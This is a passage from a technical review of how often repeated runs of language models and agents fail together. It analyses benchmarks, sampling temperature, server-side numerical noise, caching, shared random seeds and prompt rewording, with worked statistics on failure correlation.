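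*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of telephone agents, found more variation within tasks than between them. It tested 12 voice systems on calls about flights, staff benefits and technical support, using 213 scenarios with five calls each. A simulated caller spoke to the agent over a live audio connection, and a program checked whether the agent left the database in the right state. In an analysis of some of the systems, the scenario explained between 0% and 47.3% of the variance in the program-scored measures, which include task completion. The rest came from differences between calls in the same scenario.

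Even so, these calls were far from independent across scenarios. One system, built around GPT-5.4, passed the benchmark's combined accuracy test in 50.4% of calls. The test requires a completed task, statements that agree with the policy and the records, and correctly spoken names and numbers. If every scenario had been equally hard, all five calls would have failed in about 3% of scenarios. Because difficulty varied, all five failed in about 19%, roughly six times as many.

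### Why the figures differ

The share of unanimous outcomes depends on the number of runs. A model that passes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all of five runs but only a 12% chance of passing all of 20. The 82.5% in the physics benchmark is therefore comparable with the 79.7% in the programming study, because both used five runs, but not with the Thinkingbox counts. The correlation ρ does not depend on the number of runs in this way, provided the estimate removes leftover sampling noise.

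The mix of tasks has a large effect on ρ. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* attributes part of its high values to a set of problems that were mostly either easy or very hard for a given model, and predicts more variation on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. In the Thinkingbox results, ρ for Kimi-K3 is 0.58 when calculated on the 98 retail tasks alone and 0.36 on the 104 tasks from a bank's internal support desk, with the same sampling settings for both.

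Any value of ρ also needs to be reported with the average pass rate. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o had a ρ of only 0.304, but if one copy failed, a second would also fail about 95% of the time, mainly because only 6.6% of all runs were correct. The low correlation is visible in the successes, since a correct answer was followed by another only about 35% of the time.

Variation in the environment lowers ρ because it makes runs of the same task differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's sampling. In a phone call, the simulated caller's speech, the timing of each turn and the transcription can vary. One misheard character in a confirmation code can make a run fail. Bogavelli and colleagues found that among the systems that first convert speech to text, those that transcribed names and codes more accurately also completed many more tasks.

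Thinkingbox's simulated users have a milder version of this problem. Two language models audited the users' follow-up messages and flagged 6.3% of them for an unsupported or contradictory statement. The rate was 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2 and 1.7% in those with Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rates are probably lower. Even so, the simulated users may have caused some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency.

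Studies also differ in how they handle technical faults. Li and colleagues count server errors as failed runs, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* counts any run longer than two minutes as failed. Singh and Vempati repeat such runs instead. Random faults add to the sampling noise, but a question that always exceeds the time limit fails every time.

Grading errors can also vary between runs or repeat across them. About 7% of the LeetCode runs ended in a time-limit verdict, which can differ between two submissions of identical code, so some of the models' apparent randomness may come from the judge. A consistent grading error can instead make runs fail together. An early version of the physics benchmark required the output folder for one task to have a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, and none of the 42 models in the full benchmark passed. After Singh and Vempati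 removed the requirement and regraded the same files, four passed. The requirement alone had made those four fail, and it would have failed every rerun that chose another folder name.

Developers also choose which tasks and runs to keep. Li and colleagues removed tasks with broken tools, ambiguous goals or several defensible outcomes. Bogavelli and colleagues tested their scenarios in text form on leading models before using them. They also replaced calls in which the simulated caller made a mistake, about 12% of the calls in four systems they examined. Removing impossible tasks tends to lower ρ because every copy fails on them, while replacing calls spoiled by the caller tends to raise ρ because it removes random failures. The LeetCode problems were the most recent public ones, with no such selection.

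Apart from the telephone calls, the estimates of ρ from these agent and programming benchmarks range from about 0.3 to 0.95. Even at 0.3, independence is a poor approximation for someone planning to run several copies.

### Errors that repeat

An agent can fail the same task every time but make different mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order in one run and forgetting the refund in the next. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied a narrower kind of failure, the self-consistent error, in which a model gives the same wrong answer across random samples, even if the wording varies. Inconsistent errors became less frequent as models grew larger, but self-consistent errors did not.

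If that pattern is general, models improve as if their developers fixed only the occasional failures, so the average failure rate falls but a growing share of the remaining failures is common to all copies.

The Thinkingbox results allow a rough test on newer models. Failures on tasks that the model never passed rose from 15% of all runs for GPT-5.2 to 29% for GPT-6 Astra, while failures on tasks that it passed at least once fell from 39% to 13%. Astra failed less often overall, but about 70% of its failures were on tasks where all 20 of its runs failed, compared with 28% for GPT-5.2.

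In Anthropic's models, by contrast, both kinds of failure roughly halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. Failures on tasks the model passed at least once fell from 24% of runs to 13%, and failures on tasks it never passed fell from 44% to 21%. GPT-5.4, which came between GPT-5.2 and Astra, also improved on GPT-5.2, with 45 tasks it never passed compared with 77. Persistent failures can therefore become less common as models improve, but they don't always.

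This test is cruder than that of Tan and colleagues. It records whether a run failed but not whether the mistake was the same. It also can't fully separate very hard tasks from impossible ones, because a model that passes a task 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of failing it 20 times in a row. Some of the tasks without a success are therefore very hard rather than impossible. The simulated votes come closer to the original definition, because with only two candidates, two wrong predictions about the same person always match. In those votes, the newer and larger model repeated nearly all its errors. Llama's predictions varied for 10% to 16% of respondents, although the two models were about equally accurate in the 2020 survey.

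### What reruns cannot locate

Rerunning an unchanged task keeps every part of the input fixed. If all 20 runs fail, something in that input makes the model fail, but we can't tell which part from the runs alone. A confusing sentence in the policy, a badly described tool or a problem beyond the model's ability would each produce the same 20 failures and the same contribution to ρ.

The records of failed runs only partly show why the runs failed. Li and colleagues sorted the failures by what went wrong in the conversation. For GPT-6 Astra, 97% involved a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition from which the agent did not recover. Li and colleagues describe these categories as observable signs, not causes. For example, an agent that searches for the wrong customer and finds nothing might have misread the request, or the request might have been unclear.

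In a side experiment, Singh and Vempati used the same prompt 100 times to ask a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, for a file of commands to simulate top quark production. All 100 files failed, although the mistakes varied with the random sampling. Every file broke the format or command rules, and 46 also contained a plainly wrong physical setting. The grader still had an unstated rule about the folder name at the time, so some of the other 54 might have failed for that reason alone.

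Changing the input pointed to a cause. Singh and Vempati gave 42 models two versions of the same physics request, one asking for the finished commands and the other for a form with named fields, which ordinary software then converted into commands. Four models passed the first version and 33 passed the second. Part of the gap arose because the grader tolerated extra text around the form but not around the commands. When Singh and Vempati tested 17 of the models on this request and four others, with the same tolerance for both formats, the form version passed 72 of 85 times and the command version passed 11 of 85. The form also listed the required information more explicitly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of command syntax. It does show that much of the shared failure depended on how the request asked for the answer, which running the original request 100 more times could not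 have revealed.

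## Experiments that change the sampling: temperature, seeds and serving

Besides rerunning a task unchanged, experimenters can keep the input fixed and change the sampling by raising the temperature, reusing a seed or altering how the server does its arithmetic. If copies fail together because there is too little randomness, adding more should make their failures more independent. It does so in small models, often while introducing new errors, but has much less effect in the larger models that researchers have tested this way.

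### A model that makes one choice

Suppose a run comes down to one choice between a right token and a wrong one. Let Δ be the score of the right token minus the score of the wrong one. With two candidates, the softmax at temperature T gives a failure probability of

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/T))

Let Δ be +2 on 90% of inputs and −2 on the other 10%, where the wrong token has the higher score.

| Temperature | p(x) where Δ = +2 | p(x) where Δ = −2 | μ | ρ | Both of 2 runs fail | All 5 runs fail |
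|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 99.97% | 10.0% | 0.996 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 19.5% | 0.33 | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 31.5% | 0.09 | 11.9% | 2.2% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the correlation almost disappears, but two copies fail together more often. Raising the temperature moves both failure probabilities towards one half. This brings them closer together, which lowers ρ, but it also adds errors on the nine-tenths of inputs that the model was getting right. At an extremely high temperature, every run would fail with probability one half whatever the input, so failures would be fully independent and two copies would fail together a quarter of the time.

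Higher temperatures look better in the last column. They help someone who can recognise a correct answer and needs only one success in five runs, although each run is less reliable. Majority voting gains nothing on the difficult tenth, because p(x) stays above one half there at every temperature and the right choice never becomes the more likely one.

Real answers take many tokens, so raising the temperature can change which final answer is most likely. Suppose a model can open its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% at temperature 1. The first opening leads to a wrong answer and the other two lead to the right one. Greedy decoding always picks the first opening and fails, while sampling at temperature 1 succeeds 60% of the time. Whether a higher temperature helps on a particular question therefore has to be measured.

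### The same questions at three temperatures

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, came close to testing the one-choice model directly. They asked each model the questions in MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The model had to begin with the letter of its answer, and in most experiments the software stopped it after three tokens, so it could not reason in writing.

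Pinhanez and colleagues counted the questions on which a model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. When that answer is wrong, it is a self-consistent error. The table compares the lowest temperature with the highest.

| Model | Average accuracy, 0.3 → 1.0 | Same right answer 9 or 10 times | Same wrong answer 9 or 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.0% → 42.8% | 43% → 10% | 10% → 1% |
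| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 64.5% → 61.6% | 58% → 43% | 22% → 7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.5% → 46.5% | 41% → 24% | 33% → 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 82.6% → 82.3% | 81% → 77% | 15% → 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% → 80.5% | 80% → 78% | 18% → 16% |

Raising the sampling temperature removed nearly all of Llama-3-8B's repeated errors, but it also removed most of the repeated correct answers and lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. In DeepSeek 7B, it reduced repeated errors by more than two-thirds and lowered accuracy by only two points.

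Temperature had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B. At temperature 1.0, it gave the same wrong answer at least nine times in ten on 16% of the questions. It failed 19.5% of all its runs, so those questions account for at least 70% of its failures. The one-choice model suggests an explanation, because its results depend only on Δ divided by T. A language model whose scores lie four times further apart than the example's therefore behaves at temperature 1 as the example does at 0.25. If larger models separate the options more widely, the usual range of temperatures is too narrow to change their mistakes.

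Newer commercial models showed similar stability in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), which had three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview score conversations against set criteria. The paper measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Repeated calls at temperature 1 agreed with each other at 0.886 to 0.969, but a single call agreed with human raters at only 0.56 to 0.75. If the human scores are right, most of the models' errors must recur from call to call.

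Decisions about whether to refuse a request vary more. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B with five seeds at each temperature and compared single runs with the combined result from all five. Single runs matched the combined result 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures are slightly inflated because each single run was also one of the five.

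### Noise from the questions and noise from the draw

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits variance into "prediction noise", which comes from sampling, and "data noise", which comes from differences between questions. These are the same two sources that the failure correlation separates. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. We would expect a stable total if accuracy, μ, barely changed, since the total is μ(1−μ). Temperature would then only move variance from one source to the other.

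Wang's finding that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise is consistent with the high values of ρ from repeated runs, because Wang measures the noise in the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. Difficulty that both models share cancels out of that difference, so little data noise remains. That shared difficulty still makes copies of either model fail on the same questions.

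Wang also found that success probabilities across questions fit a beta distribution whose two parameters are the average accuracy, μ, and 1−μ. This distribution is U-shaped, with the model answering most questions either nearly always correctly or nearly always incorrectly. The distribution's variance is exactly half of μ(1−μ), so ρ is one half. A model that fails 20% of its runs would then fail all five runs on 5.9% of questions, compared with 0.03% under independence.

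For a single model, ρ is probably higher than one half. Wang fitted the curve to the pooled answers of several models with similar accuracy, and pooling averages out the difficulty of questions that are hard for one model but not for the others. The fitted curves also became more sharply U-shaped as accuracy rose, so ρ was higher for the more accurate models.

### Hard problems and agents

Average accuracy can stay the same across temperatures even when accuracy on individual questions changes. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) gave four small Qwen3 models problems in mathematics, programming and social reasoning. They drew 1,024 answers per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, because easy problems dominate the average.

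The results were different on the hardest problems. At temperature 0.6, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, at least once. Across all temperatures combined, it solved 73.3%, or four more problems. To check whether the extra attempts alone explained such gains, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 answers at a single temperature. After they discarded lucky guesses, the answers after the first 1,024 solved no additional problems, whereas spreading the attempts over different temperatures solved two more.

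The evidence that particular problems need particular temperatures is weak, though. In the example that Wu and colleagues examine most closely, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still have about a 14% chance of failing every attempt at 0.9. The results are clearer for eight of the 30 problems, which the model never solved in some 12,000 attempts. On those problems, no temperature in the tested range gave a second copy a realistic chance of succeeding where the first had failed.

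Temperature experiments on agents mostly report averages. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models five times on each of 20 questions at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 85% and 87%, and the other models' accuracy changed by no more than two points. The number of different action sequences per question generally grew with temperature, from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. The published results don't show whether the agents failed on the same questions each time, which we would need to know to calculate ρ.

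*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* covers far more runs, with 60,000 attempts by coding agents across 120 test runs of 500 tasks each. The spread of a model's overall scores across runs never shrank at temperature 0 and sometimes grew, in one case from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. With ten runs per setting, these figures are very uncertain, and a difference of this size could easily be chance. But there is no sign in these tests that removing the deliberate randomness makes an agent's score repeatable.

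These overall scores also give a rough estimate of ρ. Ten runs of DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1 averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. Squaring the standard deviation and multiplying by the 500 tasks gives a sampling noise of 0.05, out of a total variance of 0.215, so ρ is about 0.77. A standard deviation estimated from ten scores is imprecise, so the true ρ could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Outcomes for each task would narrow this range greatly. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions, noise estimates based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates made question by question.

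Many agents have not been compared across temperatures. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested only one temperature and calls the trade-off between consistency and capability at other temperatures "uncharted". Providers are part of the reason. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to 0 on every call but found that some model families do not apply it. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7. The service did not fully apply the temperature until the experimenters also changed a second sampling setting. Without that change, they would have reported that the agent was nearly deterministic.

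### How post-training narrows the range of outputs

Developers build most chat models in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any kind of text. Post-training then adjusts it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters or automatic graders reward.

Pinhanez and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of the same models. At temperature 1.0, the base version of Llama-3-8B gave the same answer at least nine times in ten on 11% of questions, and the instruct version did so on 50%. For IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, the figures were 11% and 44%. Much of the increase reflects more correct answers, but repeated errors also became more common. At temperature 0.3, the instruct version of Llama-3-8B made fewer mistakes than the base version, yet it repeated the same wrong answer on 22% of questions, compared with 10% for the base version. Reinforcement learning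 similarly raised both the pass rates and the failure correlations of the office agents that Li and colleagues studied.

Models also produce repetitive output on tasks with no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. At temperature 1.0, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They then raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less likely than the top one, to keep the text coherent. The similarity was still above 0.8 for 61.2% of response pairs.

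Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the far lower similarity of random pairs of responses, though they describe this only as a guide to the scale. But two answers to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas also passed a similarity of 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

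In their own data, 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models compared time to a river. In the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% did.

Both studies suggest that a model's most common idea can dominate its responses even at the highest temperatures in ordinary use. A popular metaphor isn't a failure, but if the most common idea is a mistake, most copies will make it. Neither study isolates post-training as the cause, because neither compares models before and after it.

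### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy runs can diverge because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can slightly change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. The graphics processors that run language models add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware and the workload.

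In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by running models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed at once). The accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format, and zero in a 32-bit format, which rounds much more finely. The accuracy of models that did not write out long reasoning varied by only about two points.

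Small rounding differences can change which token greedy decoding picks when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91% on one setup. On another setup, "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead and the two answers diverged.

Customers of a hosted model can see such variation without changing anything. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives an explanation from Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab. A server handles many customers' requests in a batch, and its software may do the arithmetic in a different order when the batch size changes. The calculation repeats exactly for a given batch, but a customer's request may land in a different batch each time. Engineers can write software whose results do not depend on the batch, though it runs somewhat slower. *LLM-42*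 (2026) proposes another way to make outputs repeatable.

Batching may explain why some AI judges give inconsistent verdicts at temperature 0. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had models judge the same questions repeatedly and measured how often their verdicts flipped. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict still flipped half the time at temperature 0.

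### Memory carried over between requests

Prefix caching is another source of variation. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse its stored calculations for that text. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) isolated the effect by sending requests one at a time at temperature 0, which ruled out batching and sampling as causes. The main workload was 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, run on small open models.

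Without prefix caching, all ten configurations repeated every token exactly. With caching, 36% to 91% of tasks took a different course from the uncached version. Repeated cached runs also differed from each other, because each started with whatever earlier requests had left in memory. In one configuration, turning off an additional server-wide cache reduced the number of tasks that changed between runs from 31 to 1 out of 80. Cached runs also repeated exactly when Patodiya restored the memory to a known state.

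The effect was stronger when the server stored the model's weights in fewer bits, a common way to save memory. In the most thoroughly tested model, 37.4% of tasks changed course with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Most of the increase came from the software's arithmetic for 4-bit weights. When Patodiya converted those weights back to a 16-bit format, only about a third of the tasks changed course.

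Numerical noise of this kind acts a little like a very low temperature. With 4-bit weights, the cache flipped 14 of the 33 tokens where the leading candidate was ahead by 0.03 to 0.1 in score, and none of the 8,038 where it was ahead by more than 3. The noise therefore has little direct effect where a wrong token has a clear lead, although an earlier flip can change the text that follows.

Its effect on failures was correspondingly small. Patodiya put 500 school mathematics problems to the 4-bit model with and without cached calculations. The response text changed on 45.4% of the problems, but correctness changed on only 12 problems. The published totals imply that 47 answers were wrong without the cache, 41 with it, and 38 both times. If the failures had been independent, about four problems would have been wrong both times. These totals give a correlation of about 0.85 between the two sets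 of failures.

Shared state, such as batches and caches, can break conditional independence between runs. The job-search company Indeed lists caching as one such threat in its guide to analysing repeated runs. At temperature 0, batches and caches are the only remaining source of chance. At higher temperatures, each run also draws its own tokens, so batching and caching should matter less.

### Runs that share random numbers

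Evaluators sometimes make runs dependent on purpose. In coupled generation, two runs use the same random numbers to choose their tokens. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) develops this method for comparing different models, so that neither gets luckier random numbers than the other.

They rely on a standard sampling method called Gumbel-max. The software adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are suitably distributed, this selects each token with the probability the model assigned to it. Two models that receive the same random numbers choose the same token if their probabilities are identical, and usually still do if their probabilities differ slightly.

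If model A answers a true-or-false question correctly 90% of the time and model B 80% of the time, both fail 2% of the time with separate random numbers. With shared ones, both fail 10% of the time, because every draw that makes A fail also makes B fail. Each model's own failure rate stays the same, but the variance of the difference between their scores falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so an evaluator needs fewer questions to tell which model is better. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, Corvelo Benz and colleagues reached the same conclusions with up to 40% fewer samples when the models shared random numbers.

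When two copies of one model use the same random numbers on the same input, as they do with a shared seed, their outputs are not conditionally independent. Apart from numerical noise, the second run repeats the first. An operator can accidentally cause this by setting one fixed seed for every request to make results reproducible.

Pairing the random numbers can also make copies fail together less often than they would with independent ones. In the one-choice model, each run can use a single number between 0 and 1 and fail whenever that number is below p(x). If one copy uses the number u and the other uses 1−u, they never fail together on an input where p(x) is at most one half. Where p(x) is higher, they must still fail together at least 2p(x)−1 of the time. At temperature 1 in the earlier example, this pairing lowers joint failure from 9.0% to 7.6%, and all the remaining joint failures occur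 on inputs where the wrong choice has the higher score.

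## Experiments that change the wording of the prompt

In the one-choice model, if a wrong token has a higher score than the right one, changing the temperature cannot make the right token more likely than the wrong one. Rewording the prompt can, because the language model computes the scores from the prompt's text. Each paraphrase therefore has its own failure probability. Giving copies different wordings helps more when failure depends more on the wording and less on the task.

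### Task, wording and sampling noise

Let p(t, w) be the probability that a run fails on task t in wording w, and let q(t) be its average over the wordings in use. The total variance then has three parts:

μ(1−μ) = Var(q(t)) + E[Var(p(t, w) | t)] + E[p(t, w)(1−p(t, w))]

Differences between tasks produce the first part, differences between wordings of one task produce the second, and the third is sampling noise.

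Two runs with the same wording share both the task and the wording, so their failure correlation is the sum of the task and wording parts of the variance, divided by the total variance. If each run gets its own randomly chosen wording, the two share only the task, and their correlation is the task part divided by the total. The correlation drops by the wording part divided by the total, and the probability that both runs fail drops by exactly the wording part.

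Suppose a model fails half its runs on one task in five, whatever the wording. On each of the other tasks, it fails half its runs with one wording in four and never fails with the others. The average failure rate is 20%, so the total variance is 0.16. Differences between tasks contribute 0.0225 of this, differences between wordings 0.0375, and sampling 0.1.

| Two runs with | Both fail | Failure correlation |
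|---|---|---|
| The same task and the same wording | 10% | 0.375 |
| The same task and separately drawn wordings | 6.25% | 0.14 |
| Separate tasks | 4% | 0 |

Giving each of five runs a different wording of the prompt lowers the chance that all five fail from 1.25% to 0.63%. Nearly all of the remaining 0.63% comes from tasks that are hard in every wording.

The formula assumes that each run draws its wording independently from the same pool. An operator who chooses the wordings deliberately can make joint failure less likely, because the covariance between failures under two chosen wordings can be negative, as Littlewood and Miller showed for programs from different development methods. If each task in the example had exactly four wordings and the two copies always used different ones, they could not both get the confusing wording, and joint failure would fall to 5%.

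### Sixteen runs for each family of questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants. Every model attempted every prompt six times at its provider's default sampling settings.

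The five best models passed 96% to 98% of their runs. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, the probability that at least one of sixteen runs (four on each of four prompts) succeeds. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, the probability that all sixteen succeed.

The 14-point drop reflects more than the random draw, because family pass^4 combines reruns of a prompt with changes of prompt. On single prompts, the same five models averaged 97.8% on pass@4 and 95.5% on pass^4, a gap of only 2.3 points.

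The table gives the single-prompt results for five of the 18 models. The fifth column is the single-prompt pass^4 raised to the fourth power, which is what family pass^4 would be if results on the four prompts in a family were independent.

| Model | Runs failed | All 4 runs of a prompt fail | All 4 runs of a prompt succeed | Family pass^4 if prompts were independent | Family pass^4 measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
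| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 91.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 5.8% | 87.8% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 60.9% | 13.8% | 25.6% |

If Gemini 4 Carbon's sixteen runs on each family had been independent, it would have passed about 49% of families (0.956 to the sixteenth power). It actually passed 80.5%. Allowing for dependence between runs of the same prompt raises the prediction to 77.4%. If the four prompts in a family had always succeeded or failed together, the result would have been 93.8%. Dependence between runs of the same prompt therefore accounts for about 28 points of the gap between the independent prediction and the measured result, while dependence between prompts in the same family accounts for only 3.

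These scores also give the failure correlation for runs of the same prompt. Write P2, P3 and P4 for the probabilities that two, three and four runs of one prompt all fail. The probability that four runs all succeed is then

pass^4 = 1 − 4μ + 6·P2 − 4·P3 + P4

The published scores give everything except P2 and P3, and P3 must lie between P4 and the midpoint of P2 and P4. For Gemini 4 Carbon, P2 is therefore between 3.4% and 3.6%, and ρ is between about 0.76 and 0.81. ρ is about 0.95 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and roughly two-thirds or more for each of the twelve best models.

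By contrast, Kelly and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 between different prompts of one family for the same twelve models. Depending on the model, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed run had failures on only one of their four prompts.

### Variants that change the question

Many of the variants change more than the wording, so these results support rewording less strongly than they would if the variants were paraphrases. Kelly and colleagues allowed variants to rename objects, reorder clauses or alter the layout of a picture, and did not require the answer to stay the same. In one published family, about the colours of letters, the seed question is about the second letter of every word, and the variants are about the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant. Each prompt has its own picture and answer.

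*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also divides variance between items, prompt variants and repetitions, but its standard for variants is stricter. They must keep the task, the inserted content and the answer format constant, so the colour family would not qualify.

The low correlation within families therefore probably overstates how much paraphrasing can make failures independent. Two runs on true paraphrases share the picture and the answer as well as the type of question, so they should fail together more often than runs on two of these variants. An operator also could not use most of the variants as backups, because someone who needs one particular sign read cannot give the second copy a different sign.

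The results across models also suggest that some variants are harder than others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. There were 78 failures in 108 runs on that variant, and 11 in 324 runs on the other three combined. The models came from three companies, so one model's odd reaction to a phrase is unlikely to explain the shared failures.

The selection of prompts also limits the inference. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five calibration models failed it at least once in four runs. They applied a similar rule to the variants, using seven models. If each of five models fails a prompt in 5% of runs, that prompt has a 64% chance of passing the filter, so the filter keeps prompts that models fail occasionally as well as those they fail persistently. The failure rates do not represent everyday easy questions, because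 the filter would have removed most of them.

Selection probably lowers the correlation within families as well. The filter removed families that no model ever fails, and a separate check removed families whose seed was hard for people. This leaves less variance in difficulty between families than an ordinary mixture of tasks would have. The filter did not select for chance failures by 16 of the 18 tested models, though, because those models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts.

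Kelly and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude from the near-perfect family pass@4 that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks. Family pass@4 requires only one success in sixteen runs, so a model could score 100% while always failing one prompt in every family. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of its runs, and nearly all of those failures came from prompts it failed repeatedly. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that the model failed all six times.

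Some failures did carry over from one variant to another. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in about 53 of its 3,264 runs, and all the refusals fell in six families. If they had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 44 families. Each variant had six runs, so the refusals must have involved at least nine variants, which means the model refused more than one variant in at least one family.

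### Identical and reworded runs of agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents' results vary when the prompt stays the same and when it is reworded. They tested 15 models on 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after leaving out 24 tasks with known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times with identical text. GPT-4o also wrote five paraphrases of each task for the agents to attempt. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, so for those models the differences between identical runs came mainly from numerical noise, such as the noise that batching causes.

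Their measure of outcome consistency is (2s−1)² averaged over tasks, where s is the share of successful runs on a task. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The preprint's formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so older citations of this work may give scores that are far too low. Under the corrected formula, which Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, four successes in five runs score 0.36.

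The consistency score equals 1 − 4s(1−s), so it can be converted into a failure correlation, ρ. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.829. The average of s(1−s), which measures sampling noise, is therefore 0.043, or 0.053 after correcting for the small number of runs. The total variance is 0.163, so ρ is about 0.67. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 60.3% and 0.795, which give a ρ of about 0.73. With only 26 tasks, both estimates are rough.

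For rewording, Rabanser and colleagues instead report accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original text, capped at 1. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.872, which implies that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 60% to 53%. The 15 agents' scores, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The highest-scoring agent had the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, so an agent can vary a lot between identical runs and still lose little accuracy when the wording changes.

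A ratio of averages cannot show whether paraphrasing makes failures more independent. Suppose an agent fails six of the 26 airline tasks in their original wording and six in a new wording. The ratio is 1 whether these are the same six tasks or six others. But a second run with the new wording would complete none of the failed tasks in the first case and all of them in the second. Telling the cases apart requires comparing results task by task, counting how often two runs fail together when the wording is the same and when it differs.

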